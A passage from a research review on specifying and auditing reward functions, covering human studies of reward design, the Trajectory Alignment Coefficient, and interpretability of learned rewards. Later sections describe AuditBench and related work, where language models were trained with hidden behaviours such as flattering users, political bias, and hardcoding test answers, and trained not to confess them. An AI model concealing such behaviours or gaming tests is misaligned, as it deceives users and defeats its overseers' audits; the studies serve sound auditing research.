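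Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from 2024, took the same test, and its accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. This is the best evidence so far that an automated score can rank sparse-autoencoder features as people do. But the human participants were the researchers, who have far more practice reading such features than an ordinary user. The correlation also depends on the scoring method. It was only 0.64 for a small Llama model's accuracy, and 0.48 for a score that takes less compute and is based on the similarity of the excerpts. The test involves no descriptions, so it does not validate the automated explanation scores that developers usually report.

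*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* tests an explanation score for sparse autoencoders trained on an image network. The researchers asked 16 people to look at pictures that activated a feature, describe the pattern, and predict how active the feature would be in other pictures. A language model did the same from written captions. Over 14 pictures, the human and automated scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

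We can learn little about ranking features from this correlation, because the study used only two. It shows that people and the language model tended to find the same pictures easy or difficult. Most participants correctly recognised the features as "branches" and "water", but the average correlation between their predictions and the real activity was only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. The language model reached 0.66 and 0.88, so its score would have overstated how well these people could predict the features' activity.

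Other recent studies involve people in ways that are harder to compare with a score. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at pictures and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each feature was interpretable. These answers record impressions, which may not reflect understanding. In the guessing task, people were equally confident about different representations even though their accuracy differed. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles, looking for links between its features and its errors. This is much closer to real use, but free exploration has no correct answer to measure success against.

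Researchers could test explanation scores for reward features directly by selecting several dozen features with a wide range of scores and showing people only the descriptions. Participants would see pairs of complete chatbot answers and predict which one activates the feature more. The correlation across features between the automated score and participants' accuracy would show whether the score identifies descriptions people can use.

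## Can people specify a correct reward from clear features?

A person who understands every feature in a reward can still choose the wrong weights. In several studies, people wrote or adjusted rewards using features with plain names, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". Unclear features can't explain most of the mistakes they made, so the mistakes indicate how hard it would still be to specify a reward if learned features were perfectly readable. In two of the studies, one with non-experts and one with experts, 53% of the rewards were wrong.

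### What counts as a correct reward

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) defines correctness by the behaviour that a reward produces. A trace τ is the sequence of situations and actions as a robot carries out a task. The task's domain D is the starting situation and what each action does, and the person writes the objective O.

- The specification problem is to find, for a given D and target trace τ, an objective O for which τ is the trace of an optimal solution.
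- O is underspecified if other optimal solutions produce other traces.
- O is overspecified if it is not underspecified, but a smaller correct objective is not underspecified either.

Their rewards are tables of scores, with an entry for each combination of a fact and an action. The reward for an action is the sum of its scores over all the facts that are true at the time:

R(s, a) = Σ R(f, a), summed over the facts f that are true in s.

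The reward is again a weighted sum of features, each of which is 0 or 1. Its size is the number of non-zero scores it has.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a coaster and then stop. Two routes are equally short, and the target trace takes the one that doesn't pass a laptop. Later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones, so the robot has a reason to finish quickly.

| Non-zero scores | What the robot does | Status |
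|---|---|---|
| none | anything at all | correct but underspecified |
| +10 for stopping with the cup on the coaster | takes either route | correct but underspecified |
| +10 as above; −1 for moving beside the laptop | takes the intended route | correct and minimal |
| +10 and −1 as above; −5 for stopping while holding the cup | takes the intended route | correct but overspecified |
| +10 for moving while holding the cup | carries the cup around for ever | incorrect |

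The definition of correctness is so lenient that a reward of zero everywhere counts as correct, because it makes all behaviour optimal, including the target. Rani and colleagues use this reward in one of their proofs. They regard underspecification as the more dangerous flaw because it can lead to unexpected behaviour, while overspecification may only rule out creative solutions.

### Rewards written by non-experts

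Rani and colleagues recruited 15 people online, ten of whom had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video they wrote a reward that would produce the same behaviour. They also wrote a goal, a list of facts that should be true at the end. The tasks had six or seven facts and four or five actions, so a reward table had between 24 and 35 entries. The researchers computed the optimal behaviour for each reward and compared it with the video.

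| Study | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed when facts became false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier. When people got a goal wrong, they had usually included a fact that was true during the task but not at the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot finishes by putting the suitcase down. This mistake largely disappeared when the videos showed facts becoming false.

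The percentages come from few responses. The 47% is 21 of 45 rewards, and both 67% figures are 10 of 15. Treating the 45 rewards as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 61% for the 47%, but the interval should be wider because each person wrote three rewards. Four of the 21 correct rewards were underspecified, so 17 of the 45 (38%) determined the intended behaviour. Sixteen of those 17 had more non-zero scores than necessary.

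In the last study in the table, people wrote correct rewards more often than in the main study, though they had only the suitcase task to do. Rani and colleagues conclude from this study that rewards are harder to write when the scores do not involve actions, but the figures do not show this.

Another 15 people saw finished rewards and chose which of three videos each reward would lead to. They were right 91% of the time overall and 93% for goals. These scores may overstate how much better people are at reading rewards than writing them, because random guessing would be right a third of the time and people could sometimes reject two videos without working out the best behaviour. Guessing alone does not explain the gap, since 91% would still mean that people knew about 87% of the answers if they guessed the rest at random. A fairer comparison would have people choose among three written rewards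 for a given video, or draw the path that a given reward leads to.

People took almost twice as long to write a reward as to write a goal, and 87% found goals easier. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the tasks were simple and deterministic.

### Experts who judge one step at a time

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to design a reward for an agent that moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, can eat only when it is not thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. The aim is for it to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

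A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise matches the aim exactly, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. Nearly all participants (97%) chose a more complicated reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being both is worst, and that quenching thirst is better than satisfying hunger. The resulting reward was:

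| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| neither | 1 |

The best behaviour under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though each number looks sensible. For a rough calculation, suppose that the food is nine steps from the water and that thirst returns ten steps after each drink, which is about the average. Walking to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, eating for one step earns 1, and walking back hungry and thirsty earns −9. The trip totals −5.3, while spending the same 19 steps beside the water earns 5.7.

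Most participants (83%) talked about rewards this way, ranking how good each state is by itself. Only 30% mentioned that the agent maximises total reward. One participant noticed the problem, explaining that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty might stay at the water, yet still submitted a reward that gave this state 0.5 per step.

This mistake doesn't come from unclear features, since everyone knows what "hungry" means. It would affect the cup reward too. If a user gives the robot a point for every moment the cup is far from the laptop, the robot may get more reward by never finishing the delivery.

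### Adjusting the reward to fit the algorithm

People usually correct a reward by training an agent on it and watching the result. In a survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This can go wrong because the result also depends on the learning algorithm. Let M be the true measure of success, D₁ the learning setups that the designer tried, and D a wider range of setups. Booth and colleagues call a reward r₁ overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

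average M with r₁ > average M with r₂ over D₁, but average M with r₁ < average M with r₂ over D.

Researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the hunger task under different settings. Changing the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking of the rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.07. One reward kept agents free of hunger for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps of training at 0.8, but for 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99.

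Among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had overfit. Booth and colleagues counted an expert as overfitting if one of their earlier rewards clearly beat the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold was fairly low, because a lead of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes averages only four of the 200 steps in each episode. Some leads were much larger. With one of the algorithms, one expert's earlier reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger, while their final reward led to 1,031.

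Someone adjusting a reward with clear features can therefore respond to an agent's failure by changing weights that were already right, when the problem was the training settings.

### Balancing several situations at once

The way people set the weights also matters. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), online participants used sliders to weight named features until a robot followed a path they had been shown. Normally a designer looks for one set of weights that works in every training environment. Ratner and colleagues instead let people set separate weights for each environment, and then inferred the common weights w by treating each person's setting w̃ᵢ as evidence:

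P(w̃ᵢ | w) ∝ exp(β × reward, under w, of the path that w̃ᵢ produces in environment i).

A larger β means more trust in the person. Weights become more probable if they rate all the resulting paths highly.

Thirty people did this in grid worlds, and 60 did it for a robot arm with features for its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and the table. Working on one environment at a time took 51% less time on average than working on all of them together, and the resulting rewards had 70% less regret in new environments. The features were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the procedure. Part of the gain could have come from the inference step, but the advantage in regret remained when the researchers applied a similar step to the weights people set for all environments together.

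Further tests used five kinds of terrain. The separate procedure helped when each environment contained three or four of them, but made little difference when each contained all five, because people then had to balance every feature in every environment. For the same reason, people could find it hard to weight the features in a representation with hundreds of them, even if every feature has a clear meaning.

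### A score for the whole reward

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score that helps designers check a reward without training an agent. A person ranks several examples of behaviour, called trajectories, and the reward's totals provide another ranking. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well the two agree:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

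P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward is 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Despite the large crash penalty, a driving style that crashes one time in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, more than staying parked, though most people would rather the car stayed parked. Of the six pairs among these four options, the reward ranks five correctly and one incorrectly, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

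Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners then used TAC in the hunger task. In each round, they saw two rewards and chose the one they thought better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and the ranking, 93% when they also saw TAC, and 95% when they saw TAC and a plot of the rankings. Without TAC, more than half of the participants did no better than guessing, which would give 50%.

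The test favoured TAC because the researchers generated the ranking from the same measure of success they used to judge the answers, instead of getting it from a human expert. Real preferences would be noisier and might leave out something important. Still, the study shows that even people with some expertise can learn little from reading four plainly labelled numbers.

### Eight weights for a lunar lander

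Choosing between two rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners write a reward by setting eight weights in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. The features included tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely, and participants had a description and code for each. They also saw 15 pairs of video clips, with the better landing in each pair marked by one of the researchers.

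Everyone could see the total reward for each clip and check whether their weights favoured the right clip. Six of the eleven people also saw TAC. The researchers trained agents on each person's final weights and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

| Group | TAC of each person's reward, with landing success | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Without TAC | 0.24 (0%), 0.41 (0%), 0.61 (0%), 0.64 (99%), 0.68 (0%) | 0.20 |
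| With TAC | 0.42 (0%), 0.62 (100%), 0.73 (17%), 0.75 (60%), 0.76 (100%), 0.81 (99%) | 0.63 |

The standard weights for the same eight features led to a successful landing every time, so the features were sufficient. The difference between the groups is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. In the group without TAC, one participant accounts for all the successful landings.

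The individual results also show that TAC predicts landing success imperfectly. A reward with a TAC of 0.68 never led to a landing on the pad, while one with 0.62 always did. The rank correlation between TAC and landing success, calculated from the table, is about 0.65. TAC depends on which clips people compare, and a trained agent may behave in ways that none of those clips show.

Some of the weights had the wrong sign. One person rewarded crashing with 20 points. Two others gave a positive weight to a feature described as progress toward the landing pad, and their agents never landed on the pad. This feature measures the change in distance from the pad, so it goes up when the lander moves away and needs a negative weight. The instructions explained this, but the name suggests the opposite. Disentanglement scores don't change when a feature's sign is reversed, so they would not reveal this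 problem.

Although the task felt easier with TAC, participants still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with about 50 times without it.

### What TAC adds to feature scores

The cup example shows how TAC differs from scores for features. The user again wants 2z₁ − z₂, or twice the distance minus the height. The user ranks four (distance, height) positions from best to worst as (3, 1), (4, 4), (2, 1) and (2, 3). MCC, the average correlation between matched features and factors, assumes that distance and height vary independently and equally widely.

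| Features | Weights | MCC | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance; height | 2 and −1 | 1 | 1 |
| sum; difference | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| distance plus half the height; height | 2 and −1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| distance; height with the wrong sign | 2 and −1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| distance; height | 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.18 |

In the last two rows, the reward is 2z₁ + z₂, which gives the four positions scores of 7, 12, 5 and 7. It ranks three pairs in the same order as the user, ranks two in the opposite order and ties one, so TAC is (3 − 2)/√(6 × 5) = 0.18.

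TAC detects both of these faulty rewards, while MCC is perfect in both cases. But TAC doesn't show whether the fault lies in a feature or a weight, so the user doesn't know what to fix. TAC is 1 even for the sum and difference features, which give the right reward in a form that is hard to read or adjust. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that future work extend TAC to individual features to locate the misaligned part of a reward.

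### Inferring the weights from people's answers

Because people often choose the wrong weights, it may be better to fit the weights to their comparisons than to ask for them directly. Muslimani and colleagues fitted the eight lander weights to 148 comparisons by one person. Agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with a training method based on TAC and 50% with the usual Bradley–Terry method, though the difference was not significant. The 70% rate was about the same as practitioners achieved with TAC, and significantly better than they achieved without it.

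The procedure by Shi and Knox also infers the weights from choices, but between hypothetical outcomes. If the person prefers the first of two outcomes, the weights w must satisfy w·x ≥ 0, where x is the first outcome's features minus the second's. The procedure chooses each question to cut the remaining region of possible weights roughly in half, so the number of questions needed grows as n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of weights, R the size of the starting region and ε the acceptable error. It doesn't allow for mistakes, so a single wrong answer can permanently exclude the weights the person wants. Clear features matter here too, because people have to judge outcomes described by their feature values.

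*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares two ways of using a language model to turn a written description of an aim into a reward. The model can write the reward directly, or it can judge pairs of outcomes while an algorithm fits the reward to its judgements. Fitting gave better-aligned rewards in nearly all the tests, although it needed many more calls to the model. People may also have difficulty writing rewards directly, but the experiment did not involve them.

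Demonstrations can also leave the weight of a clear feature undetermined. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the probability of a demonstrated path τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where βᵢ is how much attention the person paid to feature i. If βᵢ is zero, the weight wᵢ has no effect on the demonstration. A robot that sees the cup pass the laptop at many different distances can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the cup upright. Their method looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, names them and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and with people guiding a real arm, this recovered the intended reward significantly better than the alternatives they tested, which included random requests.

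In most of these studies, the researchers decided what the participants should want. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since a real designer also has to work out the desired behaviour. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) let people supply their own aims. Twenty-one participants defined "respectful" behaviour for an agent that picks apples near its neighbours' orchards, and nine defined ethical behaviour for self-driving cars. Participants explained their judgements of a few examples, and a language model guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others, such as whether the agent picks up garbage. The system matched individual definitions significantly better than simpler systems did, and the definitions varied widely. Participants had to recognise whether a proposed feature described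 what they cared about, but they did not have to set any weights.

### No direct test of feature scores

No published study appears to vary the DCI, MIG, modularity or explanation scores of a set of features and then measure whether people write correct rewards with them. Ross and colleagues varied the features in their slider experiments but asked people to reconstruct pictures. The reward studies kept the features fixed and clear.

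In the closest study, Bobu and colleagues had people teach features to a robot arm. They varied who taught the features and measured the error of the resulting rewards. In the 2022 version of the work, they report that the advantage of learned features was less clear when novices had taught them. But an algorithm set the weights, so the study does not show whether people write better rewards when they have better features.

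A direct test could give one group separate features for the cup task and other groups increasingly mixed ones. The mixed features should contain the same information, so that R² stays at 1 while DCI and MIG fall. Everyone would see the same target behaviour and set the weights themselves, and the researchers would measure the regret of each reward in several layouts. They would use the group with separate features to estimate how many errors people make for reasons other than mixing.

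Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If 47% of rewards are correct with clear features and 30% with mixed ones, then by a standard calculation researchers would need about 125 people per group, each writing one reward, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

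## Can people find faults by reading a reward's features?

An auditor receives a finished reward and has to work out whether it rewards what someone wanted. Reading a reward seems easier than writing one, since participants in the study by Rani and colleagues were far better at predicting the behaviour a reward would lead to than at writing a correct reward. But every feature in that study had an accurate name, and the features of a learned reward may not have one.

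### Four faults in a cup reward

Suppose the user wants the usual cup reward, which is twice the distance from the laptop minus the height. The table shows four faulty versions of this reward. In the third case, the user also wants the cup to stay upright.

| Fault | What the auditor reads | What the robot gets reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | distance 2, height 1 | distance, and lifting the cup |
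| Misnamed feature | distance 2, height −1 | distance alone, because "distance" includes half the height |
| Missing feature | distance 2, height −1 | distance and low height, even with the cup upside down |
| Feature that changes meaning | distance 2, height −1 | distance from the place where the laptop used to stand |

Only the wrong weight shows up in the list. In the other three rows, the auditor sees the two names and weights that the user asked for. Tilt is missing from the third list, but the auditor has to think of tilt to notice. To find the misnamed feature or the one that changes meaning, the auditor has to compare the feature's values with real cup positions, including some with the laptop somewhere new. A feature with leakage also looks normal in a list.

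It is much harder to confirm that a feature is missing from a reward model such as SARM, which has tens of thousands of them. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues instead start by listing target features, which people want a language reward model to favour, and spoiler features, which they don't, and then measure how the model responds to them. This would reveal a target feature that has no effect on the score, but only if somebody had listed it.

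### Measuring how well people understand a reward

People who can't say what a reward encourages are unlikely to notice what is wrong with it. Sanneman and Shah (2021) proposed four measures of how well people understand a reward: whether they can say which features matter, say how much each one matters, pick the best movement, and demonstrate it.

Their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), compared many ways of explaining a reward to people. When a reward had more features, participants understood it less well and found it more work. Direct information about the reward was effective for both simple and complex rewards, but showing all or nearly all of it increased participants' workload. Abstractions were the next most effective and reduced the workload for complex rewards. An abstraction might combine the distances from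 a laptop, a phone and a lamp into "keeps clear of electronics".

That could suit someone who only needs the general idea, but an auditor might lose the detail that matters, because the group would hide a wrong sign on the phone. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, also found that the abstraction has to suit the task and the user.

The same work tested the four measures in an experiment and analysed the results with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which measures rise and fall together. The measures fell into two groups, feature alignment (how closely a person's features and weights match the robot's) and policy alignment (how closely the behaviour the person expects matches the robot's). A good score on one is therefore an imperfect guide to the other, and a test of only features and weights can miss people who misjudge the resulting behaviour.

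*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes a similar difficulty among 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The study tested two kinds of explanation: bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent. People saw one, both, or neither, and only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

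All these experiments measured how well people understood a reward or an agent. An auditor also has to notice when the reward differs from the intended one.

### Early attempts to read learned rewards

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined rewards that had no named features. They trained networks to predict a known reward from pictures, which should be easier than learning from people's noisy choices. They then used saliency maps to guess what each network had learned, and tested each guess on pictures they had altered by hand.

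In one small grid world, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in either of two corners, and 0 otherwise. The true rule compares the pictures before and after a move to check whether the agent now covers a block that was visible before. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second picture. The agent hides the block by standing on it, so the researchers guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which gives 1 whenever no goal block is visible.

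| Altered picture | Correct reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | about 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent on one of them | 1 | about 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent on one of them | 1 | below 0 |

An auditor who looked only at training pictures would probably have named this feature "reached the goal", and the name would have fit every picture.

The fault did little harm in a new world with a goal block in both corners. The network's rewards were badly wrong there, but agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. In a world with an object that deletes all the goal blocks, the same fault would be disastrous, because the agent would head for that object.

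Michaud and colleagues found something similar in the video game Seaquest, where the network predicted the reward mostly from the score displayed on the screen. Without the display, its predictions became noisy, but an agent trained on them still did comparably well. The researchers conclude that their methods can reveal what a reward depends on and when its values will change, but not whether the change will affect behaviour.

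Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, tackle part of this problem by simplifying the reward before anyone reads it. They use the fact that many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. One can give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential shaping, and it never changes which behaviour is best. Suppose that a robot earns 1 for putting the cup on a coaster. Let the potential be minus the number of steps left, and let γ be 0.9.

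| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps away to 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 steps away to 3 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 2 steps away to 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 step away to the coaster | 1 | 2 |

The robot would gain nothing by moving back and forth to collect the shaped rewards for progress repeatedly, though an auditor might suspect that it would. From three steps away, every route that ends at the coaster earns exactly 3 more than it did before shaping, once later rewards are discounted.

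Jenner and Gleave try to undo shaping. They search for the potential that leaves as many rewards as possible close to zero, or that makes the reward vary as smoothly as possible over time. When they added shaping to a simple reward themselves, the search recovered something close to the original. The results were still hard to understand for rewards learned from simulated demonstrations or comparisons in grid worlds. The method did better on a learned reward for a car climbing a hill, though some noise remained. They think this noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, which would make it useful to an auditor. They judged how readable the rewards were from plots and did not measure how well users understood them.

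### When the robot names the doubtful feature

An auditor's work would be easier with a hint about where to look. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues have the robot itself name the features that people seem to have neglected, because they vary unusually widely across demonstrations. The robot finds them in three steps:

1. Calculate the variance σᵢ² of each feature across the demonstrations.
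2. Compare it with the variances in simulations where the demonstrator either optimizes the feature or ignores it. This is necessary because a large variance for one feature may be normal for another.
3. Choose the most probable set of neglected features, U, using

P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) × Πᵢ P(σᵢ² | feature i is ignored if it is in U, and optimized if not).

P(U) comes from a language model's assessment of which features matter to the task. If a feature was equally likely beforehand to be ignored or optimized, and the observed variance is eight times as likely for an ignored feature, the probability that people ignored it is 8/9. This method finds doubtful weights, but it can't identify a feature missing from the robot's list, and it assumes the existing names are correct.

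Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. All of them knew the four aims: keep the mug upright, near the table, away from the laptop and away from people. The robot had learned from demonstrations that neglected one aim. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions, in which the robot requested one without explanation, after showing the movement it rated best, or after naming the neglected feature. The researchers measured the true reward of the movements that the updated robot rated best, as a share of the full range of true rewards.

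| What the robot provided | Change in true reward |
|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 |
| Its preferred movement | −0.016 |
| The name of the feature | +0.021 |

The differences between naming the feature and the other two conditions are significant but small, and they depend on how the robot learned from the demonstrations. When a person had heard a feature's name, the robot treated their new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature. Without this adjustment, the change after naming was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When all three conditions used the adjustment, the differences were no longer significant. The benefit therefore came largely from knowing what people were attending to, and there is only weak evidence that naming improved their demonstrations.

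Naming the feature changed how people moved the arm. They paid less attention to the other aims, so those features varied more. The named feature also varied more between participants. When it was the arm's distance from a person, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 without an explanation to 0.099 with one, while the average hardly changed. Some participants took the request to mean keeping a safe working distance, and others moved the arm as far away as possible. So even an accurate name for something as simple as a distance can mean different things to different readers.

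After watching the robot's preferred movement, participants often misidentified the neglected feature. Even so, five liked this condition best, as many as preferred hearing the feature's name, and some said it gave them a concrete path to correct.

The study of comparisons in *Asking Smarter Questions*, also by Merker and colleagues, found that naming a feature made questions easier to answer and reduced people's perceived workload. In the simulations, however, when people had neglected only one feature, continuing to ask about it alone eventually made the learned reward worse, because the answers carried no information about how to balance it against the others. In both user studies, the researchers made sure that the named feature was the right one, whereas an auditor would have to allow for hints that name the wrong feature.

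### Sparse-autoencoder features in the hands of an auditing agent

A larger experiment on finding faults used language models, not reward functions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All had further training not to confess. An auditing agent, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

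The agent could chat with the model in every condition, and in most it also had one other tool. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many answers that the model has to continue from a given beginning | 51.6% |
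| Results of standard automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, another language model wrote the texts, conversations or beginnings. None of these tools needs access to the model's internal activity.

Sparse-autoencoder features helped little for any type of model. The agent received the names of features that were active while the model answered 50 fixed questions, after a filter had removed incoherent groups. The features clearly helped in one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. Successes rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 because names related to regulation led the agent to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

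A well-named feature was not always enough for the agent to find the fault. One model wrote code that appeared to solve impossible problems but only stored the answers to the test cases. The active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not work out what was wrong.

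Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model saw only the tool's output and made ten guesses. In the other, a language model that knew the answer judged whether individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's audits, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, a tool that continues raw text can reveal many of the behaviours that models learned from documents, but in two-thirds of the audits where the basic version was available, the agent never used it. When the automated version reliably revealed a behaviour, the agent found that behaviour in only about 15% of audits.

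For sparse autoencoders, the two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because the standalone tests used features from a single question, "What is your goal?", while the agent saw features from 50 questions. Still, the general result suggests that an explanation score doesn't reliably measure how useful features are to an auditor.

These results may not carry over to rewards. In a SARM-like reward, each feature has a weight that shows whether it matters, while the auditing agent had to work out for itself which features mattered. The autoencoder had also learned its features from the original Llama model, before the researchers added the hidden behaviours, so it may have had no features for them. People may also do better than a fairly small language model. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams discovered that a language model had a hidden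 objective connected with reward hacking.

Better features might also help. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) builds a library of features shared by several language models, then trains a second autoencoder only on the activity in a new model that the library cannot reproduce. Wu and Che planted objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, while an ordinary autoencoder did not rank it first in the model where they compared the two. An auditor of reward models could look for unusual features in the same way. But a fault shared by every model in the library, such as rewarding long answers, would count as normal.

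Wu and Che treat automatically generated names as hypotheses. They check them against new examples, altered prompts and the effects of changing the feature.

### Testing a reward by its choices

An auditor can also ignore the features and check which outcomes the reward favours. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues compares the reward's ranking of example behaviours with a person's. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest set of questions that would show whether a robot is aligned with a person, which they compare to a driving test. They call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if everything it might choose to do there is optimal under the person's reward.

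Suppose that a robot has to choose one of four positions for the cup, with (distance, height) equal to (3, 1), (4, 4), (2, 1) or (2, 3). The user's reward, 2z₁ − z₂, is highest at (3, 1). If the robot's reward is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, two questions are enough:

- Does it prefer (3, 1) to (4, 4)? Yes, if w₁ < −3w₂.
- Does it prefer (3, 1) to (2, 1)? Yes, if w₁ > 0.

Any weights that meet both conditions also rank (3, 1) above (2, 3), so a third question is unnecessary. A robot with weights of 1 and −1 correctly passes because it chooses the best available option. If (4, 2.5) were also available, the user would prefer it, but this robot would still choose (3, 1). Brown and colleagues therefore define alignment for a particular environment, though they prove that, under certain conditions, two specially designed environments are enough to verify alignment across infinitely many.

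Their main proof assumes that the robot always acts optimally for its reward, and that its reward is a weighted sum of features it shares with the person. The misnamed distance feature breaks the second assumption. If the auditor asks for the robot's weights, the answers are 2 and −1, and the robot passes. If the auditor asks for its preferences, the robot fails because it picks (4, 4), which earns 8, over (3, 1), which earns 6. Preference questions can detect some faults that checking the weights would miss. But if every question shows the cup upright and the laptop in its usual place, a robot with no tilt feature passes, and so does one whose distance feature will be wrong when the laptop moves.

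When the wanted reward is known, another option is to measure the distance between it and the whole learned reward. EPIC removes differences due to potential shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. STARC distances also convert both rewards to a standard form and size before comparing them, but they account for how actions change the environment. A STARC distance is 0 only if the two rewards rank every policy in the same order in that environment.

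If distance and height vary independently and equally widely, the EPIC distance from the wanted cup reward is 0.45 when height has the wrong sign and 0.23 when the distance feature includes half the height. It is 0 for the sum and difference features with weights of 0.5 and 1.5, because the reward is unchanged. An auditor rarely has the wanted reward to compare with. Without it, EPIC can show that two learned rewards differ but not whether either is correct, as Jenner and Gleave point out.

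| Fault | Reading names and weights | Comparing choices | Distance from the wanted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | visible if the names are right | visible if it changes a tested choice | visible |
| Misnamed feature | hidden | visible if it changes a tested choice | visible |
| Missing feature | visible if the auditor thinks of it | visible if the tested outcomes differ in it | visible if the chosen situations differ in it |
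| Feature that changes meaning | hidden | visible if the tests include the new situation | visible if the chosen situations include the new one |

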